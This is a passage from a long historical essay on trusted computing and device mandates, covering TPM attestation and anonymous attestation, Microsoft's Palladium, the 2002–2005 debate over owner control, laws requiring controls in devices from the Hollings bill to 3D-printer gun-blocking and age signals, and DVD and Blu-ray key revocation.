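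The TCG's original answer was a privacy certificate authority, a company that acts as an intermediary between the laptop and the services. The laptop's TPM creates a new attestation key, and the laptop sends the public half to the authority along with the certificate for its endorsement key. The authority replies with a secret encrypted to the endorsement key. The TPM will release the secret only if the attestation key is in the same chip, so returning the secret to the authority shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. The authority then certifies the attestation key without naming the chip, and the owner can get a different key for each service.

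The services no longer see the endorsement key, but the authority does. If the authority keeps records and shares them, voluntarily or under a court order, the services can still link the visits. The arrangement depends on an institution's discretion, much as Clipper depended on its two escrow agencies. The authority also has to be available whenever an owner wants a new key.

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published a way to avoid this in October 2004. In direct anonymous attestation, an issuer checks a TPM once and certifies a secret number inside it without learning the number. The TPM can then prove mathematically to any service that it has a certified secret, without revealing the secret or the certificate. Even an issuer working with the service could not recognize the chip. In her talk *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, Chen explained that users can also choose whether a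 given service may link their visits.

The linking works through a pseudonym. To compute it, the TPM raises a number, called the base, to the power of its secret, divides by a fixed prime and keeps the remainder. With a secret of 6 and a prime of 23, the bank's base of 5 gives 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8. The forum's base of 7 gives 117,649, which leaves 4. The bank sees 8 on every visit and the forum sees 4. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, neither can work out that the same chip produced both pseudonyms. A user who does not want even the bank to recognize the laptop can have the TPM pick a new base each time.

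If someone extracts the secret from a chip and publishes it, every service can calculate the pseudonym for that secret and refuse it. A thief who keeps the secret private is harder to catch. If he copied it into a thousand fake TPMs, a service with a fixed base might notice a thousand requests under one pseudonym. With random bases, the requests would seem to come from a thousand different chips. Any choice of base therefore involves a trade-off between privacy for honest owners and the ability to detect cloned chips.

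The design was also hard to get right. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen found a privacy flaw in the original version that an attacker could exploit just by watching, and they fixed it.

### Sealed storage and Palladium

The registers are also useful on a machine that never connects to another. In sealed storage, software has the TPM encrypt a key together with a condition, such as the register holding 62. The TPM decrypts the key only while that condition is met. On the PC with the altered bootloader, the register holds 35, so the data stays locked. The TPM has very little memory, so the PC stores the encrypted key on its disk, and the chip permanently stores only what it needs to decrypt that key.

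Microsoft wanted to do much more with this hardware. Peter Biddle, an engineer there, and his colleagues began the work in 1997, when they were looking for a way to play DVDs on a PC without letting people copy them. By 1999 they thought the design would be more useful for privacy and security. Microsoft made it public in June 2002 under the codename Palladium, and in January 2003 renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB).

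Palladium would have run a small second kernel, the nexus, alongside Windows. Windows and its programs would have run as before, while the parts of programs that handled secrets ran under the nexus. A banking program, for example, could have kept its menus in Windows and checked passwords under the nexus. Windows was too large and too old for anyone to check thoroughly, so the protected parts could have used only a short list of functions that Microsoft could examine carefully.

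The EFF's *Trusted Computing* (2003) lists four groups of features in the plan, all of which needed new hardware. They include sealed storage, remote attestation and memory curtaining, in which the hardware keeps other software out of a program's memory. Ordinary operating systems already keep programs out of each other's memory, but they do not keep out the kernel or a rootkit inside it. Curtaining keeps out even the kernel, according to *The EFF's report on trusted computing*, a summary on the Linux news site LWN.

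The remaining group was secure input and output. *Trusted Computing*, a guide from the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, describes this as a protected channel between the user and the software. The keyboard would encrypt each keystroke for the program meant to receive it, and the program would encrypt the images it sent to the screen. Spyware that recorded keystrokes or took screenshots would get nothing useful.

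The same features that could protect a bank customer from malware could also protect a film from being copied by the person watching it. Earlier copy protection was weak because the customer's PC had to contain the key. Under Palladium, a film service could use attestation to check the player before sending a film, the player could seal the key so that no other program could open it, and curtained memory would hide the key during playback. The customer could still point a camcorder at the screen or attack the chip physically, but could no longer use other software on the PC to copy the film.

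### What reached the shops

Microsoft first demonstrated Palladium in May 2003, mostly on simulated hardware because little real hardware existed. A year later it announced a redesign because customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs to use it. In 2005 it cut the plan again so that the next version of Windows, later named Vista, could ship. The EFF's Seth Schoen reported from Microsoft's hardware conference that year that Palladium, by then renamed NGSCB, was late and that the new Windows would include neither it nor remote attestation.

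The main part to survive was BitLocker, a disk encryption program that shipped with Vista. It can seal the disk's key to the values in the TPM's registers, so a thief who changes the start-up software or moves the disk to another PC cannot read the disk. But a legitimate firmware update can change the registers too, and the owner may then need a long recovery key. If the owner has not set a PIN, the TPM releases the key automatically at start-up, and researchers have read it from the wires between the chip and the processor.

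In 2008 Biddle blamed bad publicity more than anything else for the end of NGSCB, but the reluctance of software companies would probably have been enough to stop it. BitLocker needed no rewritten programs, no lists of approved software from every PC maker and no privacy authority. It also protected the owner's data from other people, so owners had a reason to turn it on. They had to turn on the chip too, because, as CIPPIC noted, manufacturers then generally shipped PCs with trusted computing disabled.

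Version 1.2 of the TPM needed replacing. American export rules had required anyone who exported chips with ordinary symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, to keep records. PC makers could not realistically comply, so the designers used only RSA, with some awkward workarounds. Osborn and Challener add that version 1.2 depended on SHA-1, a hash function that researchers had weakened. By 2013, finding two messages with the same SHA-1 hash took an estimated 2^61.5 attempts, about 370,000 times fewer than the intended 2^80. The longer SHA-256 hash did not fit into the old key format.

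TPM 2.0 can use many algorithms. China had developed its own chip with Chinese ciphers, and Dell and Lenovo put it in the PCs they sold there. China had to publish those ciphers before the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) would consider them for the new standard. Russia banned all TPMs at the time. The standard is still changing. The TCG's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* is a draft from December 2025.

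The new version also specifies that the firmware, which normally comes from the PC's manufacturer, has overall control of the chip, and that the owner has some of the same powers. Owners can create their own keys and wipe them before selling the machine, unless the firmware has disabled wiping. Only the firmware can replace the seed that produces the endorsement keys, so an owner can erase everything stored under the chip's protection but cannot give the chip a new identity.

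Microsoft announced that PCs submitted for Windows certification from 2015 would need TPM 2.0. In October 2021 it made the module an official requirement for installing Windows 11, even on PCs that people already owned. The main processor can run TPM 2.0 as firmware in a protected mode, so a separate chip is not necessary. Many owners therefore already had one and only needed to enable it in the firmware menus. Others had to find a workaround, buy a new PC or stay with Windows 10.

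Microsoft had to demonstrate Palladium mostly on simulated hardware, but a company that wants attestation from Windows 11 PCs can now expect nearly all of them to have a TPM, because Windows 11 requires one. The requirement does not make Windows 11 refuse unapproved programs or send TPM quotes to websites.

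## 2002–2005: the dispute over trusted computing

Microsoft's announcement of Palladium in 2002 started a public argument about the plan and the TPM. Critics had different objections. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, expected software companies to gain control over other people's PCs. Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, rejected the project's whole aim. Seth Schoen of the EFF liked most of the design but wanted to change one feature, remote attestation.

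### Anderson's predictions

In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, a revision of a text he first published in 2002, Anderson (2003) argued that the design would pass ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software running on it. A program's publisher would run a server that set the rules for the program's files, including which other programs could open them. The owner could not alter the program to escape the rules, and a competitor could not write a compatible program because it could not get the keys. European law lets companies study a rival's product to make their own work with it, but Anderson pointed out that this right does not guarantee they will succeed.

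Several of his predictions were specific enough to check later:

- Word processors could encrypt documents so that only the same company's products would open them. A law firm with protected files from a thousand clients would need permission from each client before it could switch to a rival program.
- More people would rent software instead of buying it. Customers who stopped paying might lose their files along with the program.
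- Courts and governments would order computers to delete documents remotely. Anderson expected the first order to concern something like a child abuse image, with libel and copyright cases to follow, and eventually a dictator's police erasing everything a dissident had written.
- Whoever ran the infrastructure would have a single point of control over the world's PCs. He imagined a US president in 2010 with a button that turned off every PC in China.
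- The chip's functions would move into the main processor, where they would be much harder to attack.
- Owners could always turn the system off, but by 2008 they might find the cost intolerable, because their files and bank accounts would depend on it.

The prediction about the processor came true. The date of 2008 was wrong, since Microsoft had given up most of Palladium by 2005. Some of the other predictions are harder to judge because they do not depend on the chip. Anderson noted that Microsoft could already restrict music files with an ordinary software update, and that trusted computing would only make the restrictions harder to escape. Software subscriptions have since become common, but they mostly rely on online accounts, so he was right about the business model but not about what would bring it in.

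### Stallman's "treacherous computing"

Stallman (2002), in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, asked who a computer should take its orders from. He proposed calling trusted computing "treacherous computing" because he thought it was designed to make PCs systematically disobey their owners. In one of his examples, a manager emails an employee a risky instruction and the message becomes unreadable before anything goes wrong, so the employee can't prove who gave the order. In another, a reporter receives a leaked order to shred audit documents, and her computer blocks her from opening it.

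Stallman did not oppose encryption, and his own project distributes an encryption program, the GNU Privacy Guard, which gives anyone who decrypts a message an ordinary file to copy or forward. A treacherous program, as he described it, would show the words on the screen but keep the file locked. He accepted much of what supporters said about the benefits, but thought it unimportant because other tools could provide them without the restrictions.

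Stallman also warned that some versions of the technology would stop people from installing free operating systems. The published specifications did not require this, as the EFF pointed out a year later, though a manufacturer could build such a machine. He had a stronger case when he argued that individuals could not settle the matter by refusing to buy. If the latest Word documents opened only on approved machines, many people would switch just to read what their colleagues sent them. He therefore called for organized opposition.

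### Schoen's objection to attestation

In an October 2003 report for the EFF, Schoen approved of sealed storage, curtained memory and secure input and output. He rejected the common claim that the new PCs would be unable to run existing software. He objected that attestation does not distinguish software changes made by the owner from those made by a virus, so it protects the computer against its owner as it would against an attacker.

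His main example was a website that admits only approved browsers. In 2003 browsers reported their names to websites, but users could change the name. Some banks claimed to require Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and customers who preferred another browser set it to identify itself as Internet Explorer. When Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned away competing browsers, their users got in the same way. With attestation, the site's operator would require a signed report of the visitor's software and refuse anyone whose browser was not on its list. Changing the browser's name would no longer work, because the owner could not fake the report. The operator could also choose browsers for reasons other than security, such as making sure that its advertisements were displayed.

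The designers replied that attestation was voluntary. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, thought this choice would mean little once people needed services that required a report. He compared PC owners to voters in a secret ballot, borrowing the point from the economist Thomas Schelling. Voters who cannot prove how they voted are difficult to bribe or threaten, and PC owners had similar protection as long as nobody could prove what software they were running. Once most customers can prove it, a service can turn away those who can't or won't without losing much business, and they lose access because of other people's choice.

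This could happen even if no company wanted to harm its competitors. Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, examined who has to do the work of making a less popular program compatible. The developers of Samba, a free replacement for Microsoft's file server, had done all of it themselves by working out how Microsoft's system communicated. If file servers and PCs had required attestations from each other, that work would have been useless until Microsoft or its customers examined Samba and added it to their lists. Schoen estimated that showing a new program to be as secure as an old one might cost millions of dollars and would require the participation of the people with the least interest in the result.

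Netrek, an online game with public source code, already had a simple software version of the problem. Its developers wanted outsiders to write their own versions of the program that players used, but to prevent cheating, the servers admitted only approved copies. People who rewrote the program therefore couldn't play with their version until the developers had checked it. This example is more persuasive than most of Anderson's scenarios because it requires no bad intentions.

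### The case for the chip

In October 2002, David Safford of IBM Research answered the first version of Anderson's FAQ and two other critics in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002), speaking for himself rather than IBM. He had one of the chips in his own PC. It could create a private key and never release it unencrypted, so a virus could not copy the key, and sealed storage could also protect his encrypted files. Anderson had written that the technology destroyed value for the user, and Safford replied that he valued this protection very much.

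He then went through Anderson's errors. Anderson had described the chip as taking charge when the PC started and running each piece of software in turn, which a passive chip cannot do. The specification had no list of approved hardware, no list of banned serial numbers and no scheme for certifying software. Owners could disable the chip in the firmware menus or, on IBM's machines, unplug it. Anderson's revised FAQ described the chip as passive, but attributed the checks for approved hardware and banned serial numbers to Palladium instead. Schoen, who had also studied Palladium, found nothing in either project that inherently stopped a PC from running any particular program.

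Safford considered DRM "stupid" and ineffective, but he did not think people should reject a technology because it could be misused. He argued that governments had made this mistake when they tried to restrict encryption because terrorists could use it. He also argued that copy protection was not the chip's purpose, since the chip had little defense against an owner with laboratory equipment, and IBM had never recorded the chips' endorsement keys, which remote attestation relies on, because no customer had asked it to.

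These were good reasons to be calm about the chips on sale in 2002, but they were less relevant to the plan for the technology. In a January 2000 white paper, which Schoen quoted, the industry alliance behind the chip had set the goal of putting the technology in every PC. The paper described a service provider checking a subscriber's machine before delivering content, much as in Schoen's example. Safford also declined to defend Palladium, the subject of much of Anderson's FAQ. He was right about what the chip did, but he did not address what companies might demand once everyone had one.

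Unlimited Freedom's blog post *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (October 2003) argued that the EFF was wrong to assume that services would be just as plentiful without attestation. It said that companies able to protect their data on customers' machines could offer services that did not yet exist, and that anyone who disliked the terms could refuse them. This is plausible for a new service, such as a cheap film rental, but it does not help the customers of a bank that already serves every browser and then starts to require a particular one.

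### Owner override

As a remedy, Schoen proposed in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that owners who were physically at the PC could order the TPM to sign a report with register values they chose.

In the toy example of measured boot, the register held 62 with the original bootloader and 35 with an altered one. Suppose a woman installs her own bootloader, but her bank accepts only 62. At the PC, she enters her owner password and tells the TPM to report 62, and the bank lets her in. A virus that altered the bootloader could not enter her password or prove physical presence, so the TPM would report 35 and the bank could refuse the connection. A report of 62 would therefore mean that nobody had changed the software without the owner's knowledge.

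Employers would keep their control over office computers, because the company owns them and would not give employees the password. But nobody could rely on a computer whose owner they distrusted. A film service could not be sure that the customer's player prevented copying, and a game server could not use attestation to exclude cheats. Projects like SETI@home, which used volunteers' PCs to search for signs of extraterrestrial life, could not be sure that the volunteers returned honest results. The EFF accepted these losses because existing PCs could not provide such assurances either.

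The Unlimited Freedom post compared the idea to fixing digital certificates by letting anyone forge them, and argued that it would be simpler to remove attestation. This criticism goes too far, since a bank could still detect a virus on an honest customer's PC. The post's better point was that sealed storage can also lock in customers, because a program can seal files so that no rival program can open them.

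Stefan Bechtold, a legal scholar who wrote for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, explained in *Owner Override* how a service could get around the override. The service could give its approved program a secret, have the program seal it, and then admit only programs that knew the secret. He also objected that the override would rule out every service that had to guard against dishonest users, not just DRM. In some cases, the override might also be illegal under anti-circumvention law.

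In *The EFF's report on trusted computing*, the Linux news site LWN doubted that ordinary users would learn to perform overrides safely. A fraudster who can talk someone into giving up a password could presumably talk them through an override too. Schoen admitted that nobody had yet done the research needed to design the controls.

Princeton CITP's blog post *Fixing Trusted Computing* supported the override. One reader thought owners would not need the industry's help, since hobbyists had sold chips that defeated the locks on game consoles, and he expected the same for PCs within weeks. Another reader replied that hardware attacks cost far more than software ones and that selling such a chip might violate the DMCA.

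The companies objected to an override on behalf of business customers. If one firm promised another to keep shared documents under certain restrictions, an override would let it break the promise undetected. Schoen responded in 2004 with designs meant to let firms enforce such restrictions on each other but not on the public. The most unusual was slow attestation, in which checking a report would take a lot of computing. If each check took ten minutes, a firm could check 100 laptops on one computer in under 17 hours, while a website with a million visitors a day would need about 7,000 computers. A determined large company could pay for that, so the scheme would have discouraged mass attestation without preventing it.

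### Competition rules as an alternative

Bechtold suggested leaving the reports truthful and regulating what companies did with them. A service could refuse a program for security reasons but would have to accept any other program that was equally secure. AOL, for example, could not have used attestation to keep Yahoo's program off its instant messaging network. The settlement of the US antitrust case against Microsoft already contained a similar rule. Microsoft had to share certain technical information with competitors and could withhold some of it for security, but not merely to prevent competition.

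This approach would keep the uses that owner override gives up. Its weakness is that a company can nearly always find a security reason for excluding a rival, a danger the judge in the Microsoft case had also noticed. Bechtold thought the United States was unlikely to adopt such a rule soon, and he did not claim it was better than owner override.

Enforcing competition law would also be slow. Anderson cited Christian Koenig, a German law professor who had concluded that the industry's arrangements appeared to break European competition law. But Anderson expected any ruling against Microsoft over trusted computing to come around 2008, when society might already depend on the technology. An override would have worked from the day of purchase, without the owner having to persuade a regulator.

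### What the industry promised

The companies resisted the override and offered written principles. Intel's draft policy for LaGrande, its processor technology for trusted computing, required that PC owners be able to choose whether to "opt-in". Intel acknowledged that much would depend on companies it did not directly control. Schoen replied that being able to switch a feature on and off is very limited control. He also pointed out that Intel knew how to bind other companies when it wanted to. Manufacturers who used a copy-protection system Intel had helped develop for digital video and music had to sign a 49-page contract with detailed rules.

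The Trusted Computing Group's draft principles of 2004 opposed using "coercion" to make people use the chip, but allowed it where an industry considered it necessary to stay in business. The drafters suggested that a bank "might not stay solvent for long" if it did not insist on attestation. Schoen found this odd because no bank insisted on attestation at the time.

Version 1.0 of the Trusted Computing Group's best practices appeared in May 2005, according to Stanford CIS's *TCG Best Practices* (2005). It described the chip as opt-in, called coercion an inappropriate use, and opposed using the technology to create barriers between products. The group admitted that it could do little to stop a manufacturer determined to ignore these principles. In his comments for Stanford CIS (2005), Bechtold praised the group's frankness but complained that it had left "security" undefined, which would make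 abuses easy to excuse. He also saw a problem with promising control to the "owner", because a mobile phone company might treat the phone as part of its network and call itself the owner, leaving the customer with the weaker rights of a user.

Anderson argued at a conference in Berlin in January 2005 that the group should have held patents on the technology and licensed them only for acceptable uses. Bechtold doubted, probably rightly, that the member companies would have agreed to pool their patents. Film studios could withhold their films until Intel and its partners wrote a strict contract, but PC owners had nobody to bargain for them in the same way.

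The Trusted Computing Group still has the principles on its website, where it dates their last update to January 2011 and lists owner control among its goals. The chip still has no owner override. This made little practical difference for a decade. In 2015 Stallman added a note to his essay saying that the TPMs in PCs were "not dangerous", because the attempt to use them for DRM had failed. In 2022 he added a warning that TPM 2.0 did support remote attestation and that some banking apps already would not run on modified Android phones.

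## 2001–2026: attempts to require controls in every device

The Trusted Computing Group said PC owners could leave its chip, the TPM, switched off. But film studios wanted Congress to require copy protection in every device that could play or copy a film. Anderson nicknamed the TPM the "Fritz chip" after Senator Ernest "Fritz" Hollings of South Carolina, who sponsored the studios' bill.

Supporters of such laws argue that a voluntary lock fails if unlocked devices stay on sale. A customer who dislikes the lock can buy a competitor's product without one, so any manufacturer that adds it risks losing business. Hollings's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002), makes this argument in its fourth finding. Companies had already agreed to put security technology in some devices, but those agreements did not stop anyone from making or using devices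 that lacked it.

### The Hollings bill

Hollings circulated a draft in 2001, the Security Systems Standards and Certification Act (SSSCA), and introduced a revised bill, S. 2048, on 21 March 2002. It applied to every "digital media device", defined as any hardware or software that did one of the following:

- copied copyrighted works in digital form
- turned digital works into images or sound
- retrieved digital works and passed them to something that could show or play them

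Copyright covers almost all recent writing, music and software, so this definition included laptops and web browsers as well as DVD players. A student who wrote a music player and put it online would arguably have counted as a manufacturer of digital media devices.

The bill would have given device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups 12 months to agree on a security standard. If they succeeded, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, would have made their standard compulsory. Otherwise the FCC would have written one itself. Even then, selling devices without the standard technology would have become illegal little more than three years after the bill became law. A computer company could therefore have rejected every proposal in the talks and still have had to build in whatever the FCC chose.

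The bill's main penalties, including prison terms, came from section 1201. They would have applied to anyone who sold a nonconforming device and to owners who knowingly removed or altered the technology. The bill exempted devices that consumers had already bought.

Hollings made some concessions. Copyright owners could not have used the standard to stop people recording television programs for lawful use at home, and any software in the standard would have had to be based on open source code as far as practicable. Device owners could then have read the code that restricted them, but changing it on their own machines would have been illegal.

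The bill was hardest to apply to PCs, because an owner can install a player without the copy protection unless the PC refuses unapproved programs. In her USENIX slide *S. 2048*, the law professor Pamela Samuelson warned security researchers that open-source players and general-purpose computers would likely be illegal under the bill.

Computer makers opposed the bill, and the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, had already criticized the draft in a letter to Hollings. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said he would block the bill, and it died in 2002. The wide definition probably hurt the bill most, because it gave the whole computer industry a reason to fight a bill about films and television. Later bills have mostly covered a narrower range of products, such as AI chips in the Chip Security Act.

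### The broadcast flag

The studios next asked the FCC for a rule covering only television. American stations broadcast digital programs without encryption, so a viewer with a tuner card in a PC could record a perfect copy and put it online. The broadcast flag was a short code that a station could add to a program to mark it as protected against redistribution. Because the code did not scramble the picture, a receiver built to ignore it would have worked normally, so the flag could work only if every manufacturer had to obey it.

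In 2003 the FCC ordered manufacturers to make digital television receivers obey the broadcast flag, a marker that broadcasters could add to a program to limit its redistribution. The rule covered demodulators, the parts that turn a broadcast signal into digital data, in all receivers made from 1 July 2005, including products for PCs. Compliance rules limited where a receiver could send a marked program. Robustness rules required manufacturers to build receivers so that ordinary users could not defeat the protection with commonly available tools. This made it very hard to sell a tuner whose software the owner could rewrite, since the owner could delete the instruction to obey the flag.

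Studios warned that they might withhold high-definition programs from free television, so the FCC considered the rule necessary to keep it viable. Nine library and consumer organizations sued. The EFF's summary of their case, *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commissions*, accused the FCC of adopting a rule drafted by the film industry that would for years dictate the design of everything from televisions to iPods and cell phones.

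The court decided the case on the narrower question of whether the FCC had authority to issue the rule. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005), the FCC cited no specific law that let it regulate how consumers used receivers after a broadcast was complete, the only time the flag had any effect. The FCC relied instead on its "ancillary" jurisdiction, a general power over matters reasonably connected with its duties. On 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the manufacturing deadline, the judges unanimously struck down the rule. They wrote that a federal agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it some, InternetNews' *Court Lowers Broadcast Flag* reported.

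The ruling left Congress free to authorize the flag. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, one senator noted that electronics companies had already begun developing compliant devices. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television* describes two bills from 2006 that would have given the FCC the authority it lacked, but neither became law. Networks continued to broadcast sports and drama in high definition without the flag, which suggests that the studios had exaggerated the danger.

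### Encrypted television without a mandate

After the ruling, stations could still have scrambled their broadcasts. Next TV's *Court Won't Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag* described this as unlikely because existing digital sets could not unscramble them. A newer broadcasting standard, ATSC 3.0, has overcome that problem by letting stations encrypt programs for receivers that are made with the necessary licenses. A private organization, the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), runs the system and certifies receivers.

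A receiver that ignored the broadcast flag would have been more useful to its owner than one that obeyed it. With encryption, an uncertified receiver cannot show a protected channel. Broadcasters therefore do not need a law to keep unlocked receivers off the market, and section 1201 already discourages people from selling tools to bypass the encryption.

The A3SA refused to certify SiliconDust's HDHomeRun receivers, so they could not decode the protected channels. SiliconDust then asked stations to turn off encryption for a national test of emergency alerts on 17 November 2026 (Kurz, 2026, *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*). Three services agreed, but most encrypted services stayed encrypted, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Silicondust* (2026).

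The AWARN Alliance, which promotes emergency alerts over the new standard, had opposed the request. In TV Tech's *AWARN*, the alliance says that "a few thousand" receivers cannot decode the signal while 18 million can, and that existing rules do not require stations to change a lawful signal to suit receivers that cannot decode it. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) defends encryption as a way to stop businesses from capturing and reselling local channels without permission (TV Tech's *NAB* (2026)). This is a fair reason to encrypt programs such as football games, but it does little to justify encrypting emergency alerts because they have no resale value.

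For now, viewers with an uncertified receiver can usually watch the older, unencrypted format, ATSC 1.0. The NAB wants to shut it down in the 55 largest markets at the end of 2028 and elsewhere at the end of 2030. After that, anyone who wanted to watch an encrypted station over the air would need a receiver approved by the A3SA, even though no law required it. The FCC has not set a date. The proposed dates are highly unlikely to hold, according to TV Tech's *LPTV Advocates Continue to Push for Voluntary 1.0 Shutdown*. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said in early December 2026 that the agency was not "all in" on ATSC 3.0 (Tayloe and Daneman, *Carr*, 2026).

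### Printers that refuse gun parts

A 3D printer makes solid objects from a design file, and the cheapest models cost a few hundred dollars. Some people use them to make guns without serial numbers. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) cites a federal count of privately made guns that police recovered in crimes. The count rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, but it does not show how many of the guns were printed. Supporters of controls in printers want to prevent untraceable guns from being printed, rather than search for them afterward.

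On 27 May 2026 New York became the first state to pass such a law. 3D printers sold there will eventually need technology that prevents them from making illegal guns and gun parts, but a state task force must first recommend standards (*As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026)). *New York Passes Law Mandating Non-Existent Technology to Block 3D-Printed Guns* (2026), from AmmoLand, a gun-rights site that opposes the law, quotes a clause under which the state need not issue regulations until the experts find the technology feasible. It reports a penalty of $5,000 for each printer sold.

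California began with a stricter bill, AB 2047. The version that the state Assembly passed by 58 votes to 19 would have required manufacturers to submit a sworn statement for every model, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Thubron reported in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers* that it would also have made it a crime to bypass the blocking software with intent to make guns. Many hobbyists replace their printer's control software with open-source versions, which the EFF argued the bill would effectively criminalize.

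Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 26 September 2026. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) explains that nothing happens until ASTM International, a private standards organization, publishes a standard for gun-blocking technology. California's Department of Justice must then decide whether the standard shows that blocking is feasible, and has up to 24 months to issue requirements. The sales restriction begins a year after that. If the department approved a standard on 1 July 2027 and took the full 24 months, the restriction would start in July 2030. If no standard appears by July 2029, the department may stop looking for one. Printers people already own are exempt.

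Both states made their laws depend on technology that may never work well enough. A blocklist of hashes would miss any slightly altered gun design. To catch altered designs, the software would have to infer an object's purpose from its shape, but gun parts often have the same shape as harmless parts, as Stevenson (2026) points out in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*. An allowlist would be more reliable, but people buy 3D printers largely to make things that nobody has approved or even designed yet.

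A state law also has the weakness Hollings described in his fourth finding. A Californian who wants an unrestricted printer could buy one in Nevada. Colorado has avoided both problems by punishing people who knowingly print guns, without placing any requirements on the printers themselves.

### Age signals from operating systems

California has had more success with a rule that covers ordinary computers. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, passed both chambers with no votes against, and Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025. From 1 January 2027, operating systems must ask for the user's age during account setup and share which of four age brackets the user is in with any app that requests it. Users do not have to prove their age. Tom's Hardware's *California introduces age verification law for all operating systems* gives the maximum penalties as $2,500 per affected child for negligent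 violations and $7,500 for intentional ones.

The original definition was nearly as broad as Hollings's. It covered anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the operating system on a computer, phone or other general-purpose device. It included volunteers who produce versions of Linux and often have no user accounts. The developers of DB48X, open-source software for calculators, concluded that their software was "probably an operating system" and said they would restrict access for Californians, according to Biometric Update's *California's OS-based age verification law challenges open-source community*.

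The two measures probably fared differently because this one requires much less of big companies. Apple, Google and Microsoft already ask for a birth date when customers create an account, and passing on an age bracket does not stop any program from running. The developers who could not easily comply had less influence than the computer industry had in 2002, but they won an exemption. AB 1856, a second law that Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, limits the duty to systems with account setup and exempts open-source developers.

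The exemption may be wider than intended. Novaknown's *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026), an article on a little-known site, notes that the wording exempts any entity that distributes an operating system or application under an open-source license. Microsoft and Google both distribute some open-source software, so they could claim exemption even for Windows and Android. A court would probably resist a reading that left the law with so little effect, but none has ruled on it.

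Another California law signed the same day, AB 1709, requires social media platforms to use the age signal to check a user's age before offering features such as autoplay, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Covered Platform Age Restrictions and Establishes e-Safety Advisory Commission*. Children can still enter a false birth date or use an exempt version of Linux. If many do, legislators will have the same argument for a stricter mandate that Hollings had in 2002.

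## 1999–2010: leaked keys and the limits of revocation

Hollings's bill could have put copy protection in every player, but it could not have kept the keys secret, because any one of millions of owners could find a key and publish it. The attestation keys in security chips have the same weakness. After the DVD's cipher was broken in 1999, the film industry turned to revocation, which stops a leaked key from decrypting new discs.

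### Why one copy is enough

The best-known argument that copy protection would fail came from inside Microsoft, in the 2002 paper *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. Peter Biddle, who had begun the work on Palladium, wrote it with England and two other colleagues. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing programs to discs that friends hand to each other. They assumed that some buyers of any mass-market work would get it into a form they could copy, that people would copy what interested them, and that fast connections linked them. On these assumptions, a lock can fail even if it stops 999,999 of a million buyers, because the remaining one can put a copy online and the others can download it without breaking anything.

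Edward Felten called this "break once, infringe anywhere" on his blog, Freedom to Tinker (2002). The Microsoft paper has a similar phrase, "break-once, break everywhere", for a narrower problem, in which a method that opens one player also opens all others of its kind. Engineers can reduce that problem by giving each player different keys, but this doesn't stop people from copying a film that is already online unencrypted.

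Biddle and colleagues thought a lock's effectiveness depended on how easily people could share copies. Even a weak lock would be highly effective if people could share only within small, isolated groups, but a sophisticated one would fail if every copy reached everyone instantly. In 2002 music was already easy to find on file-sharing networks, while downloading a film took so long that most people would sooner pay a few dollars to rent it. Biddle and his colleagues were more dismissive of proposals to make every device look for hidden marks in films and songs, and they saw Hollings's bill as a step in that direction. The detectors would typically share one secret key, which would leak within days, while customers expect their hardware to last for years.

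The DVD was the first big example. Its cipher, the Content Scramble System (CSS), used 40-bit keys, which allow only about 1.1 trillion combinations, and had no workable way to revoke a player. After the decryption program DeCSS was released, the industry could not switch to a better cipher without making new discs unplayable on players it had already sold.

### How Blu-ray revokes a player

HD DVD and Blu-ray, the rival successors to the DVD, both used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which has 128-bit keys and a way to revoke players. Every player holds a set of secret device keys. According to Jin and Lotspiech (2007), the licensing body picks a random media key, which protects the film indirectly, and each disc carries a Media Key Block containing many copies of that key, encrypted under different device keys. A player looks for a copy it can decrypt. To revoke a player, the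 licensing body makes sure that the player cannot decrypt any copy of the media key on new discs.

The simplest block would have one entry for each player. With 2³⁰ players, just over a billion, and 16 bytes per entry, it would fill 17 gigabytes, more than two-thirds of a 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc. AACS instead uses a method from Naor, Naor and Lotspiech's *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*. A stateless player needs only the disc and the keys it left the factory with, so the method works for players that never go online.

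The method arranges all players at the bottom of a tree that splits in two at every level. With eight players, the tree splits into 1–4 and 5–8, then into pairs, then into single players. Each entry on a disc is for all the players in one branch except those in a smaller branch within it.

| Revoked players | Groups that can open the disc | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–8 except 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 1–4 except 3; 5–8 except 6 | 2 |
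| 1 and 3 | 1–2 except 1; 3–4 except 3; 1–8 except 1–4 | 3 |

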